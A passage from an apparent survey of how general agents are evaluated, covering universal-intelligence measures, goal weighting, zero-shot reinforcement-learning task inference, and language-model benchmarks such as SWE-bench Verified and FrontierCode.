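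A similar construction can favour almost any agent. For any policy that a computer could carry out, including "do nothing", there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. Putting enough weight on that environment brings the policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. If AIXI used these weights, it would also follow the policy, unless it expected almost no reward from doing so. This AIXI could score close to the minimum on the original machine.

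For agents with a fixed lifetime, Leike and Hutter also construct a machine on which all agents get the same score. It scrambles which actions have which effects, and gives every scrambling equal weight. The agent does not know what its actions do, just as it did not know what the message meant in the shuffled list.

One defence is that these machines are contrived. For example, the machine that makes all agents tie has no programs shorter than the agent's lifetime in steps. A tester could require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each run the other's programs with only a short translator. But Leike and Hutter point out that the tester would then have to choose the standard machine. Their figures also suggest that the requirement might not exclude many machines. Running ordinary programs on a machine that favours a given policy takes only about seven extra bits if the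 policy is to stay in force until its expected reward falls to 0.01. The translator in the other direction grows with the complexity of the policy, so the requirement would be weakest against machines that favour very simple policies. Leike and Hutter also report that Müller tried to find a natural machine by looking at how easily machines simulate one another, but failed because the distribution he needed does not exist.

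Alexander and Hutter are more positive, suggesting that dependence on the machine may be a feature because there are many kinds of intelligence. Someone who wanted to measure chess intelligence could pick a machine on which chess environments have short programs. This is a reasonable use of the formula, but it gives up on a single ranking for all purposes. Their symmetry condition partly restores one by ruling out machines that favour reward over punishment. They add, as an exercise, that a machine can also treat all relabellings of the actions alike, so that always choosing one action scores the same as always choosing another. Legg and Veness's experiments are also somewhat reassuring, because their ranking of familiar algorithms held under small changes to the machine. But many machines could satisfy all these conditions and still rank other agents differently.

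### The relativity of AGI

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) applies the same concern to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines a task as an environment and a rule for scoring what happens in it. Whether an agent counts as an AGI depends on a set of tasks, a distribution over them, a performance measure and a budget for resources such as computing and time. The agent must meet nine conditions, including breadth, transfer of learning to new tasks, robustness and the ability to judge its own chances of success. Breadth means reaching a required score on all but a small share of the tasks, weighted by the distribution.

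Majumdar's first theorem is that an agent can be an AGI under one task distribution but not under another. The proof puts all the weight either on a task the agent does well or on one it does badly, and sets the required scores between the two results. The proof is convincing for breadth but less complete for conditions such as transfer, which a good score on a single task does not guarantee.

A second theorem concerns small changes in the distribution. Suppose the breadth requirement allows an agent to fail on up to 10% of the tasks by weight, and the agent fails at least one task. Moving 11% of the weight to that task makes the agent lose its status. The paper's abstract says that arbitrarily small changes can have this effect, but the proof covers only changes larger than the allowed failure rate. A tiny change is enough only if the agent is already at the limit, and an agent that currently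 fails on none of the weight would keep its status after a 5% shift.

An average score is less sensitive to small changes in weighting than a pass/fail verdict. If scores lie between 0 and 1, moving 1% of the weight between goals changes the average by at most 0.01, but that can be enough to turn a pass into a fail or a fail into a pass.

Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI are undefined unless they specify the distribution. This follows from the definition, but not every agent's status is fragile, because the second theorem requires a task that the agent fails. The told agent reaches each room 90% of the time, so if breadth requires a success rate of 80%, the agent passes whatever weights the rooms have.

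### Worst cases and thresholds

A tester could avoid weights by scoring each agent on its worst goal. Majumdar proves that, for a finite set of tasks, this score is the lowest average that any distribution over the tasks could give the agent. In the four rooms, worst-goal scoring ranks the agents in the same order as Richens and colleagues' failure rate, with the fixed-goal agent last. Another option is to count the goals on which an agent reaches some threshold.

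Two more agents show how these rules can give different results. The *patchy agent* always reaches A, B or C when told to, but never D. The *even agent* reaches any named room 70% of the time.

| Agent | Average, equal weights | Worst room | Rooms reached at least 60% of the time | Rooms reached at least 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchy agent | 0.75 | 0 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Even agent | 0.7 | 0.7 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

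The patchy agent does better on the average and on the higher threshold, and the even agent does better on the other two measures. Wolpert and Macready similarly note that two search algorithms may have the same average even if one wins by a wide margin on a few functions and loses narrowly on many.

Scoring each agent by its worst result removes the weights but makes the list of goals more important. Majumdar objects that a single hostile task can determine the result. If the tester added a locked room, every agent would score zero. Richens and colleagues' failure rate avoids this particular problem because it compares each agent with the best that any agent could achieve, which is also zero for a locked room.

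Hernández-Orallo also lists scoring an agent by its best case. Of these rules, only this one puts the fixed-goal agent ahead of the told agent, by 1 to 0.9. That seems a fairer measure of how well the fixed-goal agent navigates, but an agent that started in A and could not move would also score 1. He also warns that an average makes sense only if the scores are comparable. If one task has a maximum of 1 and another a maximum of 10,000, the second will dominate the total even when both are given the same weight.

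### Sorting tasks by difficulty

Another approach is to sort the tasks by difficulty before averaging. Let $\psi(h)$ be an agent's success rate on tasks of difficulty $h$. Its *capability* is the area under this curve,

$$\Psi = \int \psi(h)\,dh.$$

This is a technical use of the word, since the area measures performance. A second number, *spread*, measures how far the agent is from solving everything up to some level and nothing beyond it:

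$$S = \sqrt{2\int h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}.$$

*Generality* is $1/S$, where $S$ is the spread. On a scale from 0 to 10, an agent that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it has a capability of 5, a spread of zero and infinite generality. An agent that solves half the tasks at every level also has a capability of 5, but its spread is 5 and its generality is 0.2. An ordinary average would give both agents the same score if the tasks were evenly distributed over the scale.

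Capability and generality can vary independently. Among 496 people who attempted 23 maze puzzles, the correlation between capability and normalised generality was only 0.03. Among 48 people who completed series of letters, it was 0.36. Two simple programs that looked for arithmetic progressions in the letters had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series and missed easy ones that followed other patterns.

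Adding more easy tasks to a test no longer raises the score of an agent that is good at easy tasks, because each difficulty level counts once. But the tester must decide what counts as difficult. In a comparison of 419 programs that classified iris flowers, the more capable programs tended to be less general when a flower's difficulty depended on how many of the flowers most like it belonged to other species. They showed no comparable tendency when difficulty depended on how many steps a decision tree needed to classify the flower.

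The measures also don't solve the original problem. If the four rooms are equally hard to reach, there is only one level of difficulty, and the fixed-goal agent and the random agent both succeed 25% of the time at that level. They therefore have the same capability and generality.

### Comparisons that survive a change of weights

A tester may weight goals by how often people will want them or by how much they matter, and the two methods can give very different weights. Suppose D contains the fire alarm and accounts for 1% of requests. If the weights follow frequency, the patchy agent scores 0.99 and the even agent 0.7. If reaching the alarm matters as much as everything else together, D has a weight of one half, and the patchy agent falls to 0.5 while the even agent stays at 0.7. The right weighting depends on what the tester wants the agents for, so it can't be found by measuring the agents.

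The tester can still work out how much of a ranking depends on this decision. With goal weights $p(g)$ and success rates $V_1(g)$ and $V_2(g)$, the first agent's lead over the second is

$$\sum_g p(g)\,\big[V_1(g) - V_2(g)\big].$$

If the first agent is at least as good as the second on every goal, it scores at least as high under any weights. The told agent succeeds 65 percentage points more often than the random agent in every room, so its lead is 0.65 however the rooms are weighted.

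Other rankings hold over a range of weights. The told agent's lead over the fixed-goal agent is 0.9 minus the weight of A, so people who disagree about the exact weights can still agree on this ranking if they all give A less than 0.9. The even agent beats the patchy agent whenever D's weight is above 0.3. The order of the fixed-goal agent and the random agent is much less secure under equal weights, because it changes when A's weight passes 0.25. Publishing the success rate for each goal lets readers do these calculations with their own weights.

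One agent can score higher than another under every choice of weights only if the tester leaves out some computable environments. Leike and Hutter prove that, across all computable environments, no agent is at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere. For any two agents that behave differently, some environment gives the first the maximum reward forever and the second nothing from the point where they diverge, and another environment does the reverse.

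## Tests for agents told a target state or a reward function

A tester can give a robot its goal as a state to bring about, such as a position in a maze or an arrangement of cubes on a table. A reward function can express many more goals, such as moving at a certain speed or staying out of one corner of a room. But a reward function is harder to give to the agent, because the agent has to compress it first. A poor score may come from that compression even when the agent moves well.

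### Target states

A *value function* estimates how much reward an agent can expect from each state, usually for a single goal. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul et al., 2015) trained networks that take both a state and a goal as input, so that what a network learns about one goal can help with others.

Learning to reach target states by trial and error is slow, because an agent that rarely reaches its target rarely gets a reward. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) addresses this by relabelling failures. Suppose an agent in the four rooms is told to go to D but ends up in B. The attempt is still a good example of reaching B, so the algorithm stores it a second time with B as the goal and learns from it as a success.

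Relabelling also lets an agent learn from recordings that contain no goals or rewards. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this setting, with 8 types of environment and 85 datasets. The agent trains on a fixed dataset of recorded movements and then receives a target state. Tasks include steering a simulated body through a maze, moving cubes with a robot arm, and solving a version of the puzzle Lights Out, in which pressing a button also switches the neighbouring ones. Some maze datasets contain only disconnected pieces of route, so the agent has to join them to reach its target.

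Each environment comes with five preset pairs of a starting state and a goal. In the mazes, the agent succeeds if it gets close enough to the target (*Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching*, 2026). The standard score is the success rate averaged over the goals and the test episodes (*Dual Advantage Fields*, 2026). The goal distribution is therefore uniform over the five goals. *PathBridger* (2026) also averages over three late points in training, which makes the result depend less on when training stops.

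Some OGBench scores don't measure how an agent responds to a goal supplied at runtime. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses the benchmark's single-task variants, in which the training data already include rewards for one fixed goal.

*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) gives separate results for each goal. On one large maze, where the agent is a simple moving point, the average success rates of 13 methods range from 4% to 71%. The results for five of these methods show how much an average can hide about performance on individual goals.

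| Method | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBC | 98 | 17 | 76 | 79 | 87 | 71 |
| IVL | 94 | 0 | 100 | 3 | 44 | 48 |
| IQL | 92 | 0 | 76 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| COE | 67 | 0 | 12 | 44 | 48 | 34 |
| CRL | 23 | 42 | 67 | 13 | 21 | 33 |

IQL and COE have the same average, but IQL never reaches three of the five goals, while COE reaches four at least some of the time. CRL is the best of all 13 methods at goal 2, but its average is less than half of FBC's. FBC's lead over CRL is fairly safe, because goal 2 would need more than two thirds of the total weight to reverse it if the other four goals shared the rest equally. Results for single goals vary a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of up to 39 percentage points for the methods in the table, so small differences in one column mean little.

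Agents continue to improve, but their performance on the harder tasks is still low. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) reports that learning from short sequences of actions instead of single actions improves CRL by 32% on average across 21 environments. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 37.7% across nine OGBench environments for an agent given the target state directly.

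### XLand

DeepMind had already run a much larger test in 2021. Its paper *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* describes XLand, a system that generates three-dimensional worlds and games within them. The agent receives its goal as an input. Each goal combines simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or being near a yellow pyramid, and other players may have competing goals. The last generation of agents had played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds.

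The maximum reward differs between games, so their raw scores are not comparable, and nobody knows the maximum for most of them. The team therefore estimated the best result its trained agents could achieve on each task and divided each score by that task's estimate.

Suppose the best known scores are 100 on one task and 10 on another. An agent that scores 50 and 10 has a lower total than one that scores 80 and 2, but dividing each score by the best known score gives the first agent 0.5 and 1, and the second 0.8 and 0.2. DeepMind then compared the percentiles of these normalised scores instead of their average. An agent counted as better only if it was at least as good at every percentile considered and strictly better at one. The first agent wins here because its lower normalised score is higher than the second agent's (0.5 against 0.2), and so is its higher one (1 against 0.8).

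Scoring agents against the best known agent on each task treats hard and easy tasks alike, much as Richens and colleagues' failure rate does by comparing with the best possible agent. If every trained agent plays a game badly, the best of them still gets full marks for it until a better agent is trained, which lowers the scores of all the earlier ones. Comparing percentiles also shows only how many tasks an agent fails and how badly, not which ones.

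The final agents earned some reward on every test task that a person could complete. This breadth is impressive, but earning some reward is a much weaker result than playing well.

DeepMind's next system, AdA (2023), had to work out unfamiliar rules over several attempts at the same task, and it adapted about as quickly as people did. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes such projects as rare exceptions, because a team of developers had to adapt a commercial game engine to generate the tasks. XLand-MiniGrid, by Nikulin and colleagues, is a grid-world version of the same idea that needs far fewer resources.

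### From a reward function to a task vector

XLand's agents trained on rewards for a huge number of goals, whereas *zero-shot reinforcement learning* uses no rewards in training. The agent learns how its environment works, and at test time it must immediately act on whatever reward function it receives. Researchers often call a system trained this way a *behaviour foundation model*, because it stores many behaviours that a user can retrieve later.

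A reward function has a value for every state, and when the states are continuous, there are too many values to feed into a network. Most methods compress the function into a *task vector* $z$, a list of perhaps 50 or 100 numbers. The agent has a policy $\pi_z$ for each vector.

*Successor features* are one way to do this. The agent describes each state $s$ by a list of features $\phi(s)$ and treats every reward function as a weighted sum of them, $r(s) = \phi(s)^\top z$. It then learns how much of each feature it will meet if it follows a given policy from a given state and action:

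$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \pi\Big].$$

*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) explains that the expected total reward is then $z^\top \psi^{\pi}(s,a)$. During training, the system draws many vectors $z$ and improves each policy $\pi_z$ for the reward its vector describes, so it needs no outside reward.

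At test time, the tester supplies a sample of states with their rewards, and the system finds the weights that fit them best. This is ordinary least-squares regression:

$$z = \arg\min_{z}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(r(s) - \phi(s)^\top z)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\phi(s)\phi(s)^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(s)\,r(s)].$$

The agent then follows $\pi_z$. This policy is optimal if some weighted sum of the features matches the reward exactly and training has gone perfectly.

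*Forward-backward representations* learn the features together with the long-run behaviour of the policies. Let $M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')$ be the discounted time that an agent following $\pi_z$ will spend in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, explain how the method approximates this quantity by a product of two learned functions,

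$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s'),$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the training data in each state. The expected total reward is the time spent in each state multiplied by the reward there, added up over all states. Substituting the product gives $F(s,a,z)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \rho}[B(s')\,r(s')]$. The second factor depends only on the reward, so it serves as the task vector, and the agent chooses the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. *P-BFM* (2026) uses this construction for a humanoid robot, with a vector for the intended behaviour and a policy that adapts the movements to the terrain.

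### Four rooms and two features

An agent that moves perfectly can still fail such a test. Suppose it describes the four rooms with two features. The first is 1 in A and B and 0 elsewhere, and the second is 1 in C and D and 0 elsewhere. The tester offers a reward of 1 in A and 0 in the others, and the data cover all the rooms equally.

The average of the first feature times the reward is 1/4, and the average of that feature squared is 1/2, so the first feature's weight is 1/2. The second feature's weight is 0. The vector $(0.5, 0)$ describes a building with a reward of 0.5 in both A and B. If the agent breaks ties at random, it goes to A half the time.

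The same happens with a reward in any other room, so the average score is 0.5. The told agent, which sometimes loses its way, scores 0.9. More navigation training would not help, because rewards in A and B produce the same vector, so the agent starts without knowing which of the two rooms has the reward.

An agent can also fail when each room has its own vector. Suppose the only feature is a room number, from 1 for A to 4 for D. The regression gives weights of 1/30, 2/30, 3/30 and 4/30 for rewards in A, B, C and D, so the vector identifies the goal. But the predicted reward is the weight times the room number, and because every weight is positive, it is always largest in D. An agent that acts on the predicted reward therefore always goes to D and averages 0.25, like the fixed-goal agent. A policy trained to go to A when given 1/30, to B when given 2/30, and so on would score 1 with the same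 feature.

### Ollivier's loss

Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, gives a general account of which policy should go with each vector. Zero-shot methods usually train on some indirect objective, although researchers judge them by their average performance over many reward functions. Ollivier proposes to train on that average itself. Let $\Phi$ be the rule that turns a reward function into a vector and $\beta$ a prior over reward functions. Write $J(\pi, r)$ for the discounted reward that a policy can expect under $r$ from a randomly drawn starting state. The loss is

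$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{r \sim \beta}\big[\,J(\pi_z, r)\,\big], \qquad z = \Phi(r).$$ Apart from the minus sign, this is the average score for a single environment, with $\beta$ as the goal distribution.

The true distribution of test tasks is usually unknown, so Ollivier looks for priors that assume as little as possible about it:

- White noise draws the reward in each state independently of every other state.
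- A smooth prior, based on the Dirichlet norm, makes large differences in reward between successive states less likely.
- A goal-reaching prior puts the whole reward in one randomly chosen state.
- A scattered prior puts rewards in several random states, with random weights that may be negative.

With suitable scaling, the scattered prior approaches white noise as the number of rewarded states grows. A training program can also mix the priors by switching between them from step to step, because the loss for a mixture is the weighted sum of the separate losses.

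Many reward functions end up with the same vector. Ollivier proves that the best policy for a vector $z$ is the optimal policy for the mean of all the rewards it stands for,

$$r_z = \mathbb{E}\big[r \mid \Phi(r) = z\big].$$

For a fixed policy, expected return is linear in the reward, so averaging the expected returns over several reward functions gives the same number as averaging the reward functions first and computing one expected return.

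This explains both examples. Under the goal-reaching prior, the vector $(0.5, 0)$ represents a reward in A and a reward in B equally often. The mean reward is 0.5 in each, so no policy for that vector can average more than 0.5. With the room-number feature, each vector represents only one reward function, so the mean is that function. The agent that always goes to D fails because it acts on the predicted reward $\phi(s)^\top z$ instead of the mean reward. Ollivier shows that the predicted and mean rewards are the same under white noise, so the usual recipe for successor features relies on an unstated assumption about the goal distribution and is generally wrong for target states.

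Optimising the average can also produce odd features. Suppose that the rewards in the four rooms are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and that the agent may use only one feature. A natural choice is 1 in A and B and −1 in C and D. The agent then goes to the pair with the higher mean reward, and its expected reward is about 0.40. A feature that is 1 in A, −1 in B and 0 elsewhere ignores C and D, but it raises the expected reward to about 0.56 because the agent can go to the better of A and B.

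Ollivier finds the same pattern in any environment where the agent can reach every state and stay there, if later rewards count almost as much as early ones. With one feature and white noise or the smooth prior, the optimal agent checks the reward in two states and goes to the better one. In a building with a hundred rooms, it would have no information about a single reward placed in one of the other 98. Ollivier suggests mixing dense priors with sparse ones, but says it is unclear how much this would help. Another option is to penalise variation in performance between tasks, which discourages betting on one state.

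The paper is purely theoretical, but it bears on existing algorithms. VISR, a 2019 method with quite different origins, optimises almost exactly this loss under white noise. Forward-backward representations don't optimise it, and Ollivier argues that they have no reason to be optimal if the prior is known. They are designed to predict the long-run behaviour of many policies, which is closer to learning a model of the world than to preparing for a particular distribution of goals.

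### What the regression costs

Tu and colleagues measured how much performance agents lose in representing the goal. They kept the trained features and policies fixed and changed only how the system computes the task vector.

Least squares fits the reward across all states, so the many states with low rewards can outweigh the few with high rewards. The agent does not need such a close fit. If the true reward is 1 in state A and 0 elsewhere, a reconstruction with 0.6 in A and 0.5 in B is poor, but the agent still goes to A. Tu and colleagues' method, BLS, starts from the least-squares vector and adjusts it to raise the predicted rewards of high-reward states above those of the rest, while staying close to the original fit. The adjustment takes less than a second on OGBench.

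They tested it with five kinds of features on five maze environments and four manipulation environments. The agents in this comparison observed the state directly, not through a camera.

| Features | Average success, least squares | Average success, BLS |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0% | 18.0% |
| ICVF | 25.8% | 28.3% |
| HILP | 31.1% | 39.1% |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6% | 45.3% |
| Forward-backward | 40.8% | 44.8% |

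The forward-backward agent looks clearly better than TD-JEPA with least squares, but the two are about level with BLS, so most of the gap came from how the systems turned rewards into vectors. The averages also combine very different success rates. With BLS, the forward-backward agent's success rate is 88.8% in one medium-sized maze and 3.1% when it has to arrange two cubes. Gains were smaller with camera images, at 1.6 percentage points for the forward-backward agent.

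In the most striking comparison, on one maze, success with least squares falls from 74.3% with 50 HILP features to 9.2% with 500. With BLS, the same 500-feature agent succeeds 79.6% of the time. Someone who saw only the 9.2% result would probably conclude that the agent couldn't get through the maze.

HILP also allows a direct comparison with the agent that receives the target state, which averaged 37.7%. When a reward function describes the goal instead, the average is 31.1% with least squares and 39.1% with BLS. The two forms of instruction therefore work about equally well on average once the system handles the reward well, although the agent told the target state still does better on some manipulation tasks.

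Asadulaev and colleagues also keep the trained model and improve the vector. Their method, ZOL, estimates which states a candidate policy would visit and gives more weight to the rewards there. They illustrate the problem with a ring-shaped world where most of the data lie near the inner edge. The ordinary vector fits the rewards near that edge but blurs the pattern elsewhere, although the learned features could represent the pattern.

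In the ZOL paper's test on eight OGBench environments, ZOL raised the average success rate from 45% to 47%. When Tu and colleagues ran it on nine, it scored 40.2% against 40.8% for least squares. It did far better than least squares in one environment (33.5% against 7.6%) and far worse in another (51.9% against 69.9%). It is therefore doubtful that ZOL is better overall on this benchmark.

Asadulaev and colleagues report a clearer gain on 16 movement tasks from ExORL, a benchmark with continuous rewards. The mean return rises from 592.5 to 627.2, or about 6%. They also report an average improvement of 10%, which they get by averaging the percentage gains for each task. Both averages are correct, but the second gives an extra point of return more weight on tasks with low original scores. Two such tasks, a running task and a navigation task, account for more than half of the 10%.

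Poor observations can make an agent misidentify its task or its current state. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) separates these errors by adding noise to different parts of a forward-backward agent. Noise in the backward part causes task errors, while noise in the forward part and the policy causes state errors. This separation is useful because a low score for the complete system could come from either error.

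### Finding out the reward by acting

The regression typically needs tens of thousands of states with known rewards. Collecting these rewards is easy in a simulator but laborious if a person has to judge each state. Rupf and colleagues let the agent collect them itself. The agent starts without knowing the task, acts, observes the reward at each step and updates its estimate of the vector.

Their method, OpTI-BFM, also keeps a region $C_t$ of vectors that are still plausible. At each step it selects the policy with the best prospects under the most favourable plausible reward:

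$$z_t \in \arg\max_{z}\ \max_{w \in C_t}\ w^\top \psi(s_t, z).$$

The agent either benefits from a high reward or learns that the reward isn't high, which shrinks the region. Rupf and colleagues prove that, for a version that changes its vector only between episodes, the total shortfall after $n$ episodes grows roughly in proportion to $d\sqrt{n}$, where $d$ is the number of features, so the average shortfall per episode tends to zero. The proof assumes perfect training and a reward that the features can express.

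They tested the method on three simulated bodies with four tasks each. Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, it matched the "Oracle", a comparison agent whose task vector was computed by least squares from 50,000 labelled states. Because it uses least squares, the Oracle can have the same errors that Tu and colleagues found. Matching it means that the agent has recovered the usual task vector, which may still describe the goal poorly.

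*Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) uses a similar method in a grid of 81 squares. In one version, each of nine features marks a whole region, like the features that mark pairs of rooms. The agent found the best policy after 100 to 150 noisy observations, but every reward in the test was a weighted sum of the features. The agent explores until it has visited each region and has no reason to look into the far corners.

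In the four-room example, more experience would not help such an agent if only room A had a reward. After finding 1 in A, it expects the same in B. When it finds nothing in B, it lowers its estimate for both rooms, because it cannot record that they differ. The simple learner from the two-room example would soon learn the difference, because it keeps a separate record for each room.

### More than one environment

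All these zero-shot tests vary the reward within an environment the agent has trained in. Grigsby and colleagues also vary the environment. They compare behaviour foundation models with *meta-reinforcement learning*, in which an agent trains on many tasks with rewards so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. AdA is a meta-reinforcement learning agent.

The first test uses a grid of coloured squares. Rearranging the squares makes a new environment, and changing the reward on each square makes a new goal. The behaviour foundation models adapted to new rewards on a single layout, but their performance collapsed when training included several layouts. The meta-learning agent adapted to new layouts and new rewards only after training on a wide variety of both.

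Grigsby and colleagues then combined the two approaches in MetaBFM, a system that estimates how its current environment works and can be set to explore, to follow rewards as a meta-learner does, or to infer a task vector. They trained it on 10,000 variations of a simulated walking body, always rewarding forward walking. In the reward-following setting, it roughly matched ordinary meta-learning at that task. Ordinary meta-learning failed when the test rewarded walking backwards, crouching or walking in a crouch. In the task-vector setting, MetaBFM kept improving on these goals over many episodes, although it was noticeably worse at walking forwards than in the reward-following setting.

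On MetaWorld, a set of tabletop tasks for a robot arm, MetaBFM again matched ordinary meta-learning on the 45 training tasks but failed on the five held-out tasks in both settings. Grigsby and colleagues then added a simpler goal to all 50 environments, which was to reach a hidden target known to be within the arm's range. Success improved steadily with practice in the task-vector setting but stayed near chance in the other settings.

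## Tests that state the goal in words

A tester can give a language model almost any goal by writing a sentence. This avoids the task vectors that lowered zero-shot agents' performance so much, but an instruction may have several meanings, and the grader may apply a criterion that isn't in the instruction. The test also measures how well the model understands the request.

### From the intended goal to the grade

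In a test that states the goal in words, somebody with a goal in mind writes an instruction. The system interprets the instruction and acts on its interpretation, and a grader then scores the result.

Suppose the tester in the building with four rooms wants the agent to go to C and writes "go to the meeting room". If B is also a meeting room, the instruction doesn't identify the goal, and even a perfect navigator has only a 50% chance of choosing the right room. If C is the only meeting room, the agent may still misread the instruction and go to another room, or it may understand the instruction but get lost on the way. It may also reach C and fail because the grader's program checks for a particular chair that isn't in the instruction.

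All these failures look the same in the results. If each of the four steps goes right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the score is $0.95^4$, or about 81%. A reader can't tell from that score how much of the loss came from the system.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, came across most of these problems when they wrote a test of elementary questions for language models. They began with families of closely related questions. People could solve the original question in 251 families, but an audit removed 115 of those families for faults such as ambiguous wording or images, incorrect reference answers and trouble with the automatic grader.

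About 8% of the wrong answers to the remaining questions came from misreading the request. For example, a model would give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle even though the question had changed the key condition. Other failures came after the model had understood the task. In 42 of 132 failures on simple text procedures, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. Another language model classified these errors, so the counts are approximate.

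### Graders that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The system receives a bug report or feature request, along with the code as it was before a human programmer dealt with it. It must then change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI published the set in 2024 after three experts screened each of 1,699 candidate problems for unfair tests and unclear descriptions.

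The screening missed many flawed problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required details of one specific solution. One problem is to make a diagram-drawing tool take account of type hints in Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description doesn't mention, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description left out. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests check fixes for three bugs because the original programmer had fixed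 three at once.

The two examples fail at different steps. In one, the original programmer intended all three fixes, but the instruction left out part of that goal. In the other, the function's name was incidental to the feature, so the fault lies entirely with the grader.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are flawed. If a system could pass them only by guessing or remembering a hidden requirement, the highest score it could get without doing so would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the test may have had little room to measure further improvement.

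Systems did pass some of these problems, apparently from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. The flawed tests therefore favoured models that had seen the answers over models that worked only from the description, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

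The coding company Cognition instead asks whether a project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, would merge the system's change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an earlier version of the benchmark combined hidden tests with a checklist written by maintainers. The checklist covers correct behaviour, damage to existing functions, clean style and the project's own conventions.

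The current version, FrontierCode 2.0, has 132 tasks in real open-source projects. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm runs each task three times and grades the results with tests and a checklist that a language model applies. A change that fails any essential check scores zero. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the best score in its comparison.

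A maintainer's judgement is much closer to what someone who reports a bug wants than a test for one function name is. But a bug report rarely explains a project's conventions, so the system has to infer them from the existing code. A low score may mean that the system programs badly or that it missed an unwritten part of the request. The language model that applies the checklist can also make mistakes.

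### An index of agent tasks

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines FrontierCode with eight other tests in its Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 gives equal weight to four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general questions.

| Test | What the system has to do | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Produce files for long business projects | 91 | 15% |
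| AutomationBench-AA | Carry out workflows in simulated office software | 657 | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change open-source code | 132 | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks at a command line | 66 | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out research workflows at a command line | 70 | 15% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve problems with numerical, symbolic or code answers | 40 | 10% |
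| AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions without guessing | 3,000 | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer reasoning and knowledge questions | 1,000 | 10% |

Weighting the categories equally gives individual tasks very unequal weights. A task in AA-Briefcase counts about 22 times as much as one in AutomationBench-AA. This is defensible, since a business project takes far more work than a routine office task.

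Industry experts built the projects in AA-Briefcase. The agent receives a task and source files such as emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts. It has up to 500 steps to produce its documents and no internet access. It cannot ask anyone to clarify an unclear request, so it has to choose an interpretation and note its assumptions when it submits the work. It may also give up and explain why, for instance if the request is incoherent. An able assistant would often ask about an unclear request, but the test gives no credit for that.

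Language models grade the documents by checking each one against a list of requirements and by comparing pairs of them for the quality of their analysis and presentation. Artificial Analysis combines the results into an Elo rating, then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1, so a rating of 1,500 becomes 0.5. An agent's score therefore depends partly on which other agents' work the judges compared with its own.

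AutomationBench-AA needs no such judges because a program can inspect the simulated software at the end. The program checks objectives, which the agent has to bring about, and guardrails, which hold at the start and must not be broken. Avoiding side effects is part of the goal, so an agent that meets nine of ten objectives scores 0.9 if it leaves all the guardrails intact and 0 if it breaks one.

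Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first at its highest effort setting in November 2026. Scores are harder to compare over time, because the firm changes the mix of tests as models improve, so an unchanged model can score differently from one version to the next. When Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 in September, it dropped a science test that models had saturated, added harder tasks and gave more weight to private questions.

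### Instructions in a simulated world

*SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent from Google DeepMind that follows instructions in 3D virtual worlds and can discuss them with the user. Its skills carried over to photorealistic worlds generated by another model, Genie 3, where it improved further by learning from experience it generated itself.

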